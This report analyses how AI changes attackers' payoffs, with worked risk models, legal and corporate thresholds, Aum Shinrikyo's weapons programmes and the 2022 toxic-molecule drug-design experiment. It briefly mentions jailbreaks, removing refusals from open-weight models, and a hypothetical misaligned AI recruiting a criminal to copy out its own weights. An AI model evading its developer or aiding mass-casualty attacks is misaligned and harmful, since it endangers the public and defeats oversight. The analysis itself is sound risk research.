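# AI misuse and catastrophic risk: how AI changes the payoffs for people who intend harm

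## What a malicious actor weighs, and which terms AI changes

AI misuse is deliberate harm that someone causes with the help of an AI system, whether acting alone, for a group or for a state. The harm can range from a forged invoice to a weapon that kills thousands. The smaller harms are already familiar. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, reviewed research papers and incident reports and found that criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people through phishing messages, voice fraud and deepfakes. The most severe harms are still largely forecasts, in which AI help with biology, chemistry or hacking would let a few people kill on a mass scale or cut off services that a whole region depends on.

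In a survey published in 2024, Grace and colleagues asked about 1,300 AI researchers how much various scenarios worried them, and 73% reported "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is the source for this figure and cautions that respondents could be worried because they thought the scenario was likely, because they thought it would be terrible, or both.

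Even before AI, people who intended harm weighed whether a plan would work, what it would cost, whether the police would catch them and what they would gain. AI can change each of these by a different amount, and a large change in one may matter little if another stays the same.

### Misuse beside misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) sort the ways AI can do severe harm into four areas, according to who, if anyone, has bad intent.

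- **Misuse:** the user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Their example is a hacker who turns an AI system on critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the system itself knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system does harm without knowing it. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.
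- **Structural risks:** the harm comes out of the dealings of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

The division is practical because the risks call for different defences. A company guards against misuse by vetting users, watching for suspicious requests and securing its models, and against misalignment by treating its own system as an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues do not claim that the areas are separate or that they cover every risk. A misaligned system might, for instance, recruit a criminal to help it copy its own parameters out of the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

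Their definition's reference to the developer's wishes is awkward because it excludes cases where the developer intends the harm, such as when a government builds a model to crush its opponents or a company's leaders use their own model to commit a crime. From here on, this report defines misuse more broadly, as harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about, whatever the developer wanted.

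### The person supplies the goal

An optimisation process is anything that searches among possible actions for those that best serve a goal. In misuse, a human supplies the goal, and the AI, which need not be faulty, searches for plans that might work and does the reading, writing, coding and correspondence that the plan requires.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss the misuse of AGI, a hypothetical AI superior to humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. An AI system is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. An aligned AGI controlled by people with malicious goals will therefore pursue bad outcomes effectively. They add that large-scale misuse seems to depend on alignment. A badly misaligned system would be useless to someone who wants to set up a dictatorship with the help of AI, because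 he needs it to follow his instructions reliably.

They call this a tradeoff but don't claim that it is logically unavoidable. They think some ways of aligning AI would, in principle, not increase the risk of misuse, but argue that many current techniques plausibly do. They add that the same tradeoff might exist for today's systems, with both risks less severe.

Companies already train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a well-aligned model follows its developer over a malicious user. This is why it is more useful to ask whom a model is aligned with than whether it is aligned. But refusals have limits. Users can jailbreak a model by finding wordings that get around its refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can retrain it to stop refusing, and its maker cannot recall it. Refusal training also offers no protection when the developer is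 the malicious party.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates dangers that come from a model's failures from those that come from its competence, and puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the second group. Making a model more reliable therefore reduces the risk of mistakes but may increase the risk of misuse.

### The attacker's payoff

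A simple rule describes when an attack is worth attempting, from the attacker's point of view:

p × B > c + q × S

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is the value of success to the attacker, c is the money, time and effort the attack takes, q is the chance of capture, and S is how bad the punishment would be for him. The attacker goes ahead if the expected gain exceeds c plus the expected punishment.

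The rule descends from the economics of crime, and in particular from an essay that Gary Becker, a Chicago economist, first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of that essay, proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Criminals, on this account, differ from other people in their benefits and costs, and need not differ in their basic motives. In Becker's equation the offender receives an income Y from the crime, "monetary plus psychic", and loses the equivalent of a punishment if a court convicts him. With q and S for the chance and size of that loss, his expected utility is

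q × U(Y − S) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

where U is the utility he derives from a given income. (Becker himself wrote p for the chance of conviction, which invites confusion with the chance of success.) For someone indifferent to risk as such, the expression shrinks to Y − q × S. Becker's offender gets Y for certain. An attack may fail, so p × B − c takes the place of Y, and the rule above follows.

Becker also offered an explanation for the old saying among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, this holds only if offenders like risk. He cited two studies of seven felonies in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Nobody has shown that this finding carries over to the people at issue here. But suppose it does, and AI halves q by letting someone do alone and at home what used to take several accomplices, any of whom might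 have talked. Doubling the sentence would not then restore the old level of deterrence, and there is little room to increase the sentence for mass murder anyway.

The rule fits some attackers poorly. An attacker who intends to die has no reason to fear prison, so q × S drops out and only the chance of success and the cost remain. An impulsive attacker doesn't weigh the terms at all, and is limited by what he can do before the impulse passes. For an ideological attacker, B may be so large that the inequality holds at almost any p, or he may value the attempt itself, as martyrdom or as a message, even if it fails.

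Becker answered part of this. He wrote that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, and psychic income covers motives other than money. But if B can stand for any satisfaction an attacker might take, an analyst can fit the rule to every attack after the event, and it will predict none of them. The rule still gives the direction of change. For a given motive, a higher p or a lower c or q makes an attempt more attractive, or at least no less so. Where the motive is so strong that the inequality always holds, the question becomes whether the attacker has the means at all, which again depends on c and p.

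The rule also uses the attacker's own estimates. A chatbot that makes a hopeless plan sound feasible raises his estimate of p without changing the true p. This would lead to more attempts and more failures, and perhaps more arrests.

### Which terms AI can move

AI most clearly changes the cost of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) notes that advanced cyberattacks have always demanded time, expertise, tools and infrastructure. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, could take an expert months. The framework proposes putting together a "basket" of typical attacks, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation, and tracking what each stage of each attack costs as AI improves. This would show where AI has made attacks cheaper, which a model's score on a general test does not.

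AI raises the chance of success when it supplies knowledge or skill that the attacker lacks. It can raise or lower the chance of capture. Someone who plans a crime on a company's hosted chatbot leaves a record with that company, which may ban him or alert the police, while running an open-weight model on his own machine leaves no such record. The attacker's benefit, B, can grow if AI lets one attack reach more victims. Legislatures and courts set the punishment, S, and AI hardly affects it.

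The calculation is simpler for crimes committed for money, because the criminal can count B in dollars. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a cyberattack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the fixed cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on a program with ten million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so before AI, criminals concentrated on popular software and treated every victim alike. If AI does the development work, obscure programs become worth attacking. If AI also reads what it finds on each machine, the criminal can adjust his demand to each victim.

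Carlini and colleagues also note that if a language model gets one attempt in ten wrong, a fraudster loses only about a tenth of his income, because he makes thousands of attempts. For someone planning one large attack, an error at a single critical step may ruin the plan or kill him. While the model remains unreliable, its help is therefore worth much more to a fraudster than to a would-be mass murderer.

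### From one attacker to society's risk

Society bears the sum of what all attackers do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written at the organisation SaferAI, break that sum into four factors:

risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

They estimate the number of actors and the number of attempts separately because AI can affect the two for different reasons. A better payoff draws in new people, while faster work lets each person try more often. They also split the chance of success into the steps that an attack requires, each with its own probability. They begin with attackers who use little or no AI, estimating those figures themselves from historical frequencies and past cases, and a specialist then reviews the estimates. For attackers who have an AI model of a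 stated ability, they ask experts for a best guess and a plausible range, then run simulations to carry the uncertainty through to the total.

The chance of success, p, is both one of the four factors and part of the attacker's rule for deciding whether to act. When AI raises p, the product of the factors therefore grows in two ways, because existing attackers succeed more often and some people who had judged the attempt hopeless now find it worth making.

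*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. It argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, so if AI multiplied that number by orders of magnitude, the risk would grow by orders of magnitude too. This holds only if the newly capable people are as likely as the existing ones to want a pandemic and to get through every other step. They may be more likely to want one, since a decade of scientific training probably filters out some dangerous people, or they may fail at steps where advice doesn't help. The formula should use the number of people who want a pandemic and for whom the inequality holds, and the number of people with the skill is a poor proxy for that.

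### A worked example

In an invented example, an attack has four steps that must all succeed: planning, obtaining materials, production and delivery. Without AI, their chances of success are 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, each assuming that the earlier steps have worked, so the whole attack has a 0.01, or 1%, chance. In arbitrary units, success is worth 100 to the attacker and the total cost, c + q × S, is 5. The example has 100 such attackers, who each make an attempt once every ten years on average, or ten attempts a year in total.

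| | Planning | Materials | Production | Delivery | Chance of success | p × B | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| AI helps with planning | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8% | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| AI helps with production | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5% | 5 | 0.5 |
| AI helps with both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9% | 9 | 0.9 |

Production is the bottleneck, the step with the lowest chance of success. An AI system that turns a mediocre planner into an excellent one adds less than a percentage point to the overall chance of success, and even perfect planning could only double it. Help with production could multiply it by as much as ten. So showing that a model gives good advice on some part of an attack proves little without knowing which part holds attackers back. OpenAI applies the same idea in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May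 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties. A model reaches the second of three tiers for hacking if it gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling their operations.

Help with planning still has some value, however. Once AI has raised production to 0.5, better planning raises the total from 5% to 9%, a gain of four percentage points, compared with 0.8 before. Because improvements multiply, a capability that looks harmless can become valuable to attackers when a later model eases the bottleneck.

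Under this rule, someone who values success at B = 100 and faces a cost of 5 has no reason to attempt the attack at a 1% chance of success, is indifferent at 5%, and has reason to try at 9%. People value success differently, which is why 100 people tried even at 1%. At that chance, the attempt is worth making only for those whose B is above 500. At 9% the threshold falls to about 56, so the attempt becomes worth making for everyone whose B lies between those figures. If these new entrants double the number of actors to 200, successes rise from 0.9 to 1.8 a year. This is eighteen times the original rate, with a factor of nine from better odds and a factor of two from new entrants. The arithmetic does not show whether real populations contain many people in that middle range.

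AI can raise an attacker's chance of success by making attempts faster and cheaper, even if each attempt is no more likely to work. If the chance of production stays at 0.1 per attempt, but AI makes attempts quick and cheap enough for the attacker to make ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent. They are seldom fully independent, since an attacker who lacks a skill on one attempt will usually lack it on the next, but the example shows why speed counts as uplift.

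Finer steps are easier for an expert to estimate and show where the difficulties are, but every list of steps leaves out routes that a real attacker might take. Murray and colleagues discuss this weakness of the model at length. An attacker who gets stuck at production may look for a plan that doesn't require it. AI helps with this kind of search, so a fixed list will tend to understate what an attacker using AI can do.

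### Substitution towards profitable crime

The inequality is a minimum condition. In Becker's original version, an offence must also be more attractive than the other uses of a person's time, including other offences, and he cites evidence that offenders substitute one crime for another. AI raises the return on many crimes at once, and may raise it far more for fraud and extortion than for killing.

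In the same example, the attack has a net payoff of 9 − 5 = 4 with AI's help. If the same person could make 2 from online fraud without AI and 6 with it, he would still choose fraud, even though the attack has become worth making on its own. Cheap, capable AI could even draw someone who wants money away from violence.

How reassuring this is depends on the attacker's motive. Substitution leaves fewer attackers who are motivated by money, but someone who wants deaths will not accept money instead, and may well commit fraud first to pay for the attack. Substitution also does not limit the damage, because the attacker's benefit, B, is separate from society's loss. Ordinary crime could therefore cause a catastrophe that nobody planned. For example, an extortionist who locks the computers of a hospital group or a fuel supplier hopes for an ordinary ransom, but the harm to everyone else may be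 a thousand times what he stood to gain.

### Marginal risk

Attackers had libraries, search engines, ready-made hacking tools and hired help before they had chatbots. Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds beyond these. Guo and colleagues define it for cybersecurity as threats that AI introduces or amplifies, through intentional misuse, "beyond traditional attack methods". In the example, there would be 0.1 successes a year without AI, so the marginal risk is the increase from 0.1 to 0.9, or to 1.8 with the new entrants.

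How much a model seems to add depends on the baseline. If evaluators compare each new model with those already on the market, each will seem to add little, and many small additions can accumulate without anyone objecting to the total. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* avoids this in its biology tiers by measuring help to novices against a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI applies a related test in its other framework, on severe risks, where it tracks a capability only if the danger is novel, among other criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

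California has written a version of the idea into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, "from a source other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.) The phrase "other than a foundation model" stops one company from citing another company's chatbot as the public source. The wording comes from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial archive copy of the act. The exclusion covers only information, so it fits best a model that answers questions. It has little bearing on an AI agent, a system that takes many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, because the agent adds labour even if every fact it uses is public.

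### Defenders change the same terms

Defenders can work on every factor in the two formulas, and they have AI too. Shah and colleagues describe several kinds of measures. Refusals and limits on who may use a model raise c and lower p. Monitoring raises q. What they call societal readiness leaves an attacker who obtains a dangerous capability with less to attack, for example by using AI to repair flaws in critical infrastructure quickly.

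A bottleneck helps defenders because they can lower the attacker's overall chance of success by making that one step harder. Suppose that in the worked example AI helps with both planning and production, and defenders respond by cutting the chance of successful delivery from 0.4 to 0.1. The overall chance of success falls from 9% to 2.25% without any change to planning or production. This reduces p × B to 2.25, so the attempt is again not worth its cost of 5. Measures that limit the damage from a successful attack reduce society's risk directly, and they also reduce B if the attacker cares about the scale of the harm.

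This makes defence look easier than it is, since attackers choose the time and the target, while defenders have many targets to cover. Guo and colleagues expected AI to favour attackers in the short term, but thought the balance could eventually shift towards defenders if they coordinated on better risk assessment, systems that are secure by design, and early access to new models for defenders. Their evidence dates from 2025 and covers only cybersecurity, and their evidence on software attacks came largely from demonstrations in research settings. It does not carry over to biology, where software updates cannot replace defences such as vaccines or hospital beds.

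### What counts as a catastrophe

The last factor in society's formula is damage, and writers who warn of "catastrophic" misuse have very different amounts of it in mind.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, set the threshold at 100 people. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A hacker who closely directs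 an AI system through a $2 billion attack therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although this is plainly misuse.

OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm is much higher than California's. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which governs how the company handles its most dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial threshold is hundreds of times California's. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* was vaguer about the human toll, referring to severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". Since May 2026 OpenAI has used two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, in line with Californian law, while OpenAI (2026), which announced that document, described the *Preparedness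 Framework* as still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

Academic definitions can set a higher threshold. Chin reserves "catastrophic" for widespread and significant harm, and gives several million fatalities as an example. An attack that killed 200 people and injured few others would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's higher one, and would be at least ten thousand times smaller than Chin's example. The chance of success also depends on the threshold, because an attacker who could cause the smaller harm may have almost no chance of causing the larger one. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe is therefore of little use unless it states the number of deaths.

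## Aum Shinrikyo: money and intent without enough skill

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s and released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, trained scientists and a leader who wanted an apocalypse. Its attempts are a baseline for how far a rich and determined group could get without AI, using books, university training and its own staff.

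The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed imprisoned members of the cult. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the study's findings on the biological programme, but Bleek worked on the early stages of the research, so his account is not an independent check. Both accounts depend on what prisoners chose to recall more than a decade later.

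### Aims, money and scientists

Shoko Asahara founded the group as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would avert. He later taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

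Its members had already killed by then. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. The next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who was trying to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. About a dozen people in the inner circle committed the cult's crimes themselves. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone to leave.

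The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and wasted some of its effort on fantasies. Members went to Serbia to research earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. But it also had people with relevant training. The head of the biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine before doing doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

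### Failure in biology, partial success in chemistry

The cult seriously tried to make two biological weapons and failed both times. In 1990 members sprayed large volumes of a home-made liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. A second effort, begun in 1992, also harmed no one. Bleek thinks the cult most likely had no dangerous organism in either case.

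The chemical programme got further. Several attempts to assassinate people with chemicals failed, but the cult learned to make one nerve agent in quantity. On 27 June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges hearing a case against the cult. Eight people died, one of them in 2008, and more than 500 were injured. The police treated a man who lived nearby as a prime suspect, although the gas had left his wife in a coma.

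On 20 March 1995, members released the same agent on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* counts 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. A newspaper column quoted in Wittes's *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) gives 6,252 injured, and some later counts put the deaths at 14. Asahara had wanted to start a war that would end the world.

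Wittes also reprints the study's summary, which concludes that the chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested, and that chemical weapons are probably more accessible than biological ones to groups that want to kill many people. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained when he presented the study that biology requires a "hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas in chemistry someone with the right training can follow a recipe.

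### What an AI adviser could have changed

Danzig's "feel" is an example of tacit knowledge, which people seldom write down or cannot easily put into words. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is practised physical skill, such as handling laboratory instruments. Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a method that somebody could explain but nobody has documented well. Communal tacit knowledge arises when people from different specialisms combine what they know. Sandbrink expects AI assistants to help with the weak and communal kinds but do little for the somatic kind, at least until laboratory robots take over the manual work.

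In the four-step model of planning, materials, production and delivery, the cult had trouble at every step.

Ignorance hurt the cult's planning. Sandbrink reports a hypothesis that the lead biologist misunderstood a basic distinction in the science he was relying on. ChatGPT readily explained the distinction in June 2023. A textbook would have explained it too, but people don't look up what they don't know they have misunderstood. Sandbrink argues that a chatbot can raise points the user did not think to ask about, so AI may add more than the comparison with a textbook suggests. Advice could have corrected this failure more easily than any of the cult's others.

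The cult also had trouble getting materials. It avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared that investigators would trace a purchase. Advice would not have removed that fear or supplied a physical organism.

Sandbrink and Bleek disagree about how much difference help could have made at the production step. The lead biologist had access to written protocols for a procedure that one of the two projects depended on, and still failed. Sandbrink thinks he might have succeeded with an AI that gave him tailored instructions and helped him find his errors. Bleek judges the task almost certainly beyond the cult's members. Sandbrink's view is more plausible if the man lacked weak tacit knowledge, and less plausible if he lacked practice with living bacteria, as Bleek and Danzig suggest. This disagreement can't be tested directly, but later trials have measured how much AI helps novices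 with laboratory work.

The cult struggled with delivery in both programmes and had accidents throughout. Advice might have helped members avoid the crudest mistakes, but they would still have had to build and test the equipment without poisoning themselves.

Poor feedback made all of this worse. When a release harmed nobody, the cult could not tell whether the organism, the production or the delivery was at fault. It also ignored the feedback it had. Mice exposed to the first product had shown no ill effects, but members sprayed it anyway. An AI system could have pointed out that this result suggested the product was harmless, but someone with authority would have had to listen. Asahara concluded from the failures that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into a dead end.

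The cult's hierarchy let it start and fund programmes quickly, but it also gave power to people who, according to the study, were badly placed to assess the work, a problem that better advice does not fix.

AI might have helped Aum most with secrecy. Its leaders did the key work themselves, which kept the work secret but cut them off from people with the skills they lacked. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same choice between secrecy and skill. An AI adviser makes that choice easier because a small circle can consult something like an outside expert without recruiting someone who might talk, though a hosted chatbot may keep a record of the conversation. Sandbrink makes a similar point about state programmes. The Soviet Union and Iraq both struggled to coordinate large teams in secret, and AI that did scientific work on its own would let smaller teams attempt as much.

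Advice could not have prevented police attention, and even lax policing delayed the cult. Japan had no law that specifically banned making poison gas. When neighbours complained of a foul smell, officers collected samples but did not have them analysed until after the subway attack. But in autumn 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not revive the biological work until 1992.

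Bleek calls the biological failure "over determined" because if the cult had overcome one obstacle, another would probably have stopped it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan has three steps that must all succeed, and each has a 10% chance. The plan then has a 0.1% chance of success. An expert who raises one step to 90% increases the overall chance to 0.9%, while a mediocre adviser who raises all three to 50% increases it to 12.5%. Mediocre help with every step can therefore be more useful to such a group than excellent help with one. But the adviser must be able to help at every step, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes that biological knowledge is only one part of the chain.

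Researchers draw different lessons from the failure. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* infers that a deadly biological attack may be far harder than some accounts suggest. Bleek partly agrees, but he blames the cult's bungling as much as the inherent difficulty, and a more competent group might not repeat its mistakes. Danzig and colleagues stress the cult's persistence. Its successes came after and alongside serious failures, so a group's failed attempts may be a warning that it will succeed later.

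### How many people want mass death

A dangerous technology causes the most harm only when someone uses it destructively, whether through what Torres (2016) calls "error or terror" in *Agential Risks*. Torres complained that the literature on threats to humanity had described the technologies at length but neglected the people who might use them.

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, take up the neglected half. Among eight billion people, they argue, it is almost certain that at least a handful want to end the world, because of misanthropy, delusion or some private system of belief. They find three outlooks that could lead a whole group to the same aim:

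- **Cathartic utopianism**, the belief that the present world must perish so that a better one can follow. Aum belongs here.
- **Extreme environmentalism**, which holds that humanity, or at least its civilisation, has to go so that other life can flourish.
- **Strong negative utilitarianism**, a moral theory that makes the reduction of suffering the only aim, from which someone might conclude that ending all human life would be a kindness. They know of no violent group that has adopted it.

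They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. One reason they give is that a lone individual can hardly do harm on this scale at present, so it would take a group whose members share the motive, and few ideologies could produce such a group.

Aum suggests that the need to recruit others is a weaker constraint than it sounds. Asahara drew in people who were looking for a purpose, so he did not have to find a dozen who already wanted an apocalypse. His circle persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, apparently often without knowing what the facilities were for. AI could weaken the constraint further if it did work that now takes several people. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves name AI among the advances that may lower the barriers considerably.

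Most terrorists have much more limited goals than ending humanity. A group that wants its country to change its abortion laws, for example, has no reason to want everyone dead. Terrorists have mostly used guns and bombs, and Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread an airborne biological weapon: Aum's and the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

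However, attackers who use simple weapons do not necessarily have limited aims. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, yet his manifesto recommended biological weapons, though no evidence has emerged that he had any. According to Feltes (2021), academics and analysts usually rate terrorism with such weapons as unlikely because they think the weapons are hard to acquire. If that difficulty explains this record, the record is little reassurance once AI has reduced the difficulty, but it remains reassuring if the explanation is limited aims. Both surely contribute, and the number of past attacks alone does not show how much each matters.

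### A small pool when capability spreads

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the best-known argument that even a small number of people intent on mass destruction is too many. Bostrom calls the people who would act to destroy civilisation, even at high cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if each person had only a small chance of wanting to destroy a city, a large enough population would contain hundreds who did, and civilisation could not survive them.

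His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something as bad. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

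Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. One estimate is that 30,000 people are able to create new pathogens. At exactly one in a million, the expected number of them with the motive is 0.03, which means about a 3% chance that even one has it. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million people, the expected number would be 30, and if everyone had it, the number would be about 8,000.

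The result depends heavily on the share of people who have the motive, which nobody has measured. If that share were one in a billion, the expected number among 30 million capable people would again be only 0.03. The calculation also assumes that skill and motive are unrelated, but Aum combined them by recruiting people who already had degrees.

Bostrom argues that halving the residual, the pool of willing attackers, might cut the risk from easily available weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. Suppose the residual has 8,000 members, and the number needed is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between one and 8,000. Halving the residual prevents catastrophe only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, and the chance of that is log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8%.

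The number of groups needed to destroy civilisation depends on how far the harm from one successful attack spreads. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction. One group would be enough if the same five people could release a disease that kills billions, and he expects civilisation would then fall within a few years. He names Aum among the groups that would probably have used such a weapon.

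Deterrence does little against people who accept their own destruction, so Bostrom looks to prevention, up to constant surveillance of everyone. He acknowledges that he barely discusses the drawbacks of this. One drawback, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman, is that a government could use the fear of world-ending terrorists as a pretext for brutality or totalitarian control. Aum's history suggests that measures far short of total surveillance can help, since three arrests over a land deal led the cult to dismantle its laboratories. But Aum had land, factories and thousands of members, and a few people with a capable AI system would give the police much less to notice.

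## The 2022 experiment that made a drug-design model search for toxic molecules

Aum Shinrikyo's chemists copied a weapon that a state had developed decades earlier. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that drug-design software could propose chemical weapons, including some that may never have been made.

Urbina and his co-author Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. In the opening of the 2022 paper, which Ekins reproduces in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the team admits that it had never thought about how someone might misuse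 its work.

### A penalty turned into a reward

The company's software joins a generative model, which proposes new molecules, to predictive models, which score each proposal. The scores steer the search. When the company is looking for a medicine, a molecule gains points if it seems likely to act on the intended target in the body, and loses points if it seems likely to be poisonous. In simplified form:

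score = predicted activity − predicted toxicity

For the experiment, the team changed one sign:

score = predicted activity + predicted toxicity

In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, although the training data had not contained them. Many others were new, and the software predicted they would be more toxic than the known ones. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* adds that the work took a bit of programming and a computer from 2015. Urbina told the magazine that the work felt no different from the company's ordinary projects.

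The experiment is a clear example of misuse in which people give an optimisation process a harmful goal. The researchers changed only the objective, not the search procedure. The software did not malfunction, and nobody had to jailbreak it because it had no refusals to get around. The company could not have removed the dangerous knowledge without spoiling the product, because the software has to identify toxic molecules in order to avoid them.

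However, the people who set the new goal were experts who knew which properties to reward and could tell which results were plausible. A novice with the same program might not have known what to ask for.

### A proposed molecule is not a weapon

The team did not make or test any of the 40,000 molecules. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about having run the program, and decided not even to narrow the list by computer. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop there. But because the molecules were never tested, nobody knows how many of the predictions were correct.

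Many of the toxicity predictions may well have been wrong. When a search rewards high predicted toxicity, the top of its list will include both molecules that are toxic and molecules that the predictor wrongly rates as toxic. Only laboratory work can tell them apart, and a chemist who made and tested one molecule a week would need about 770 years to get through the whole list.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, objected that past programmes have shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. An attacker would still have to work out how to make the substance, obtain the ingredients, produce enough of it without poisoning himself, and spread it. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

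In the payoff rule, the experiment lowered one part of the cost, c, by making the search for candidates almost free. It improved planning but not materials, production or delivery, so the chance of success, p, hardly changed. The chance of capture, q, probably stayed much the same too. The value of success, B, would rise for someone who wants many deaths only if a new substance were deadlier and he could make it.

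A list of thousands of candidate molecules would have helped Aum little, because it struggled to make and spread a substance it already knew about. A state programme with good chemists and its own laboratories could do more with the list, because it is better able to carry out the remaining steps.

The team proposed waiting lists to check users' credentials, and online access that would let a company limit what its software produces. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such rules were premature until someone had shown that the technology could readily lead to weapons. These rules would also be limited in practice, because the company had built its program on software similar to freely available tools. Publishing the work was also a worry. The Swiss laboratory approved the paper before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more details from a text the team had already censored. In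 his slides, Ekins still asks whether the work should have been done.

### Redesigned proteins and the screening of DNA orders

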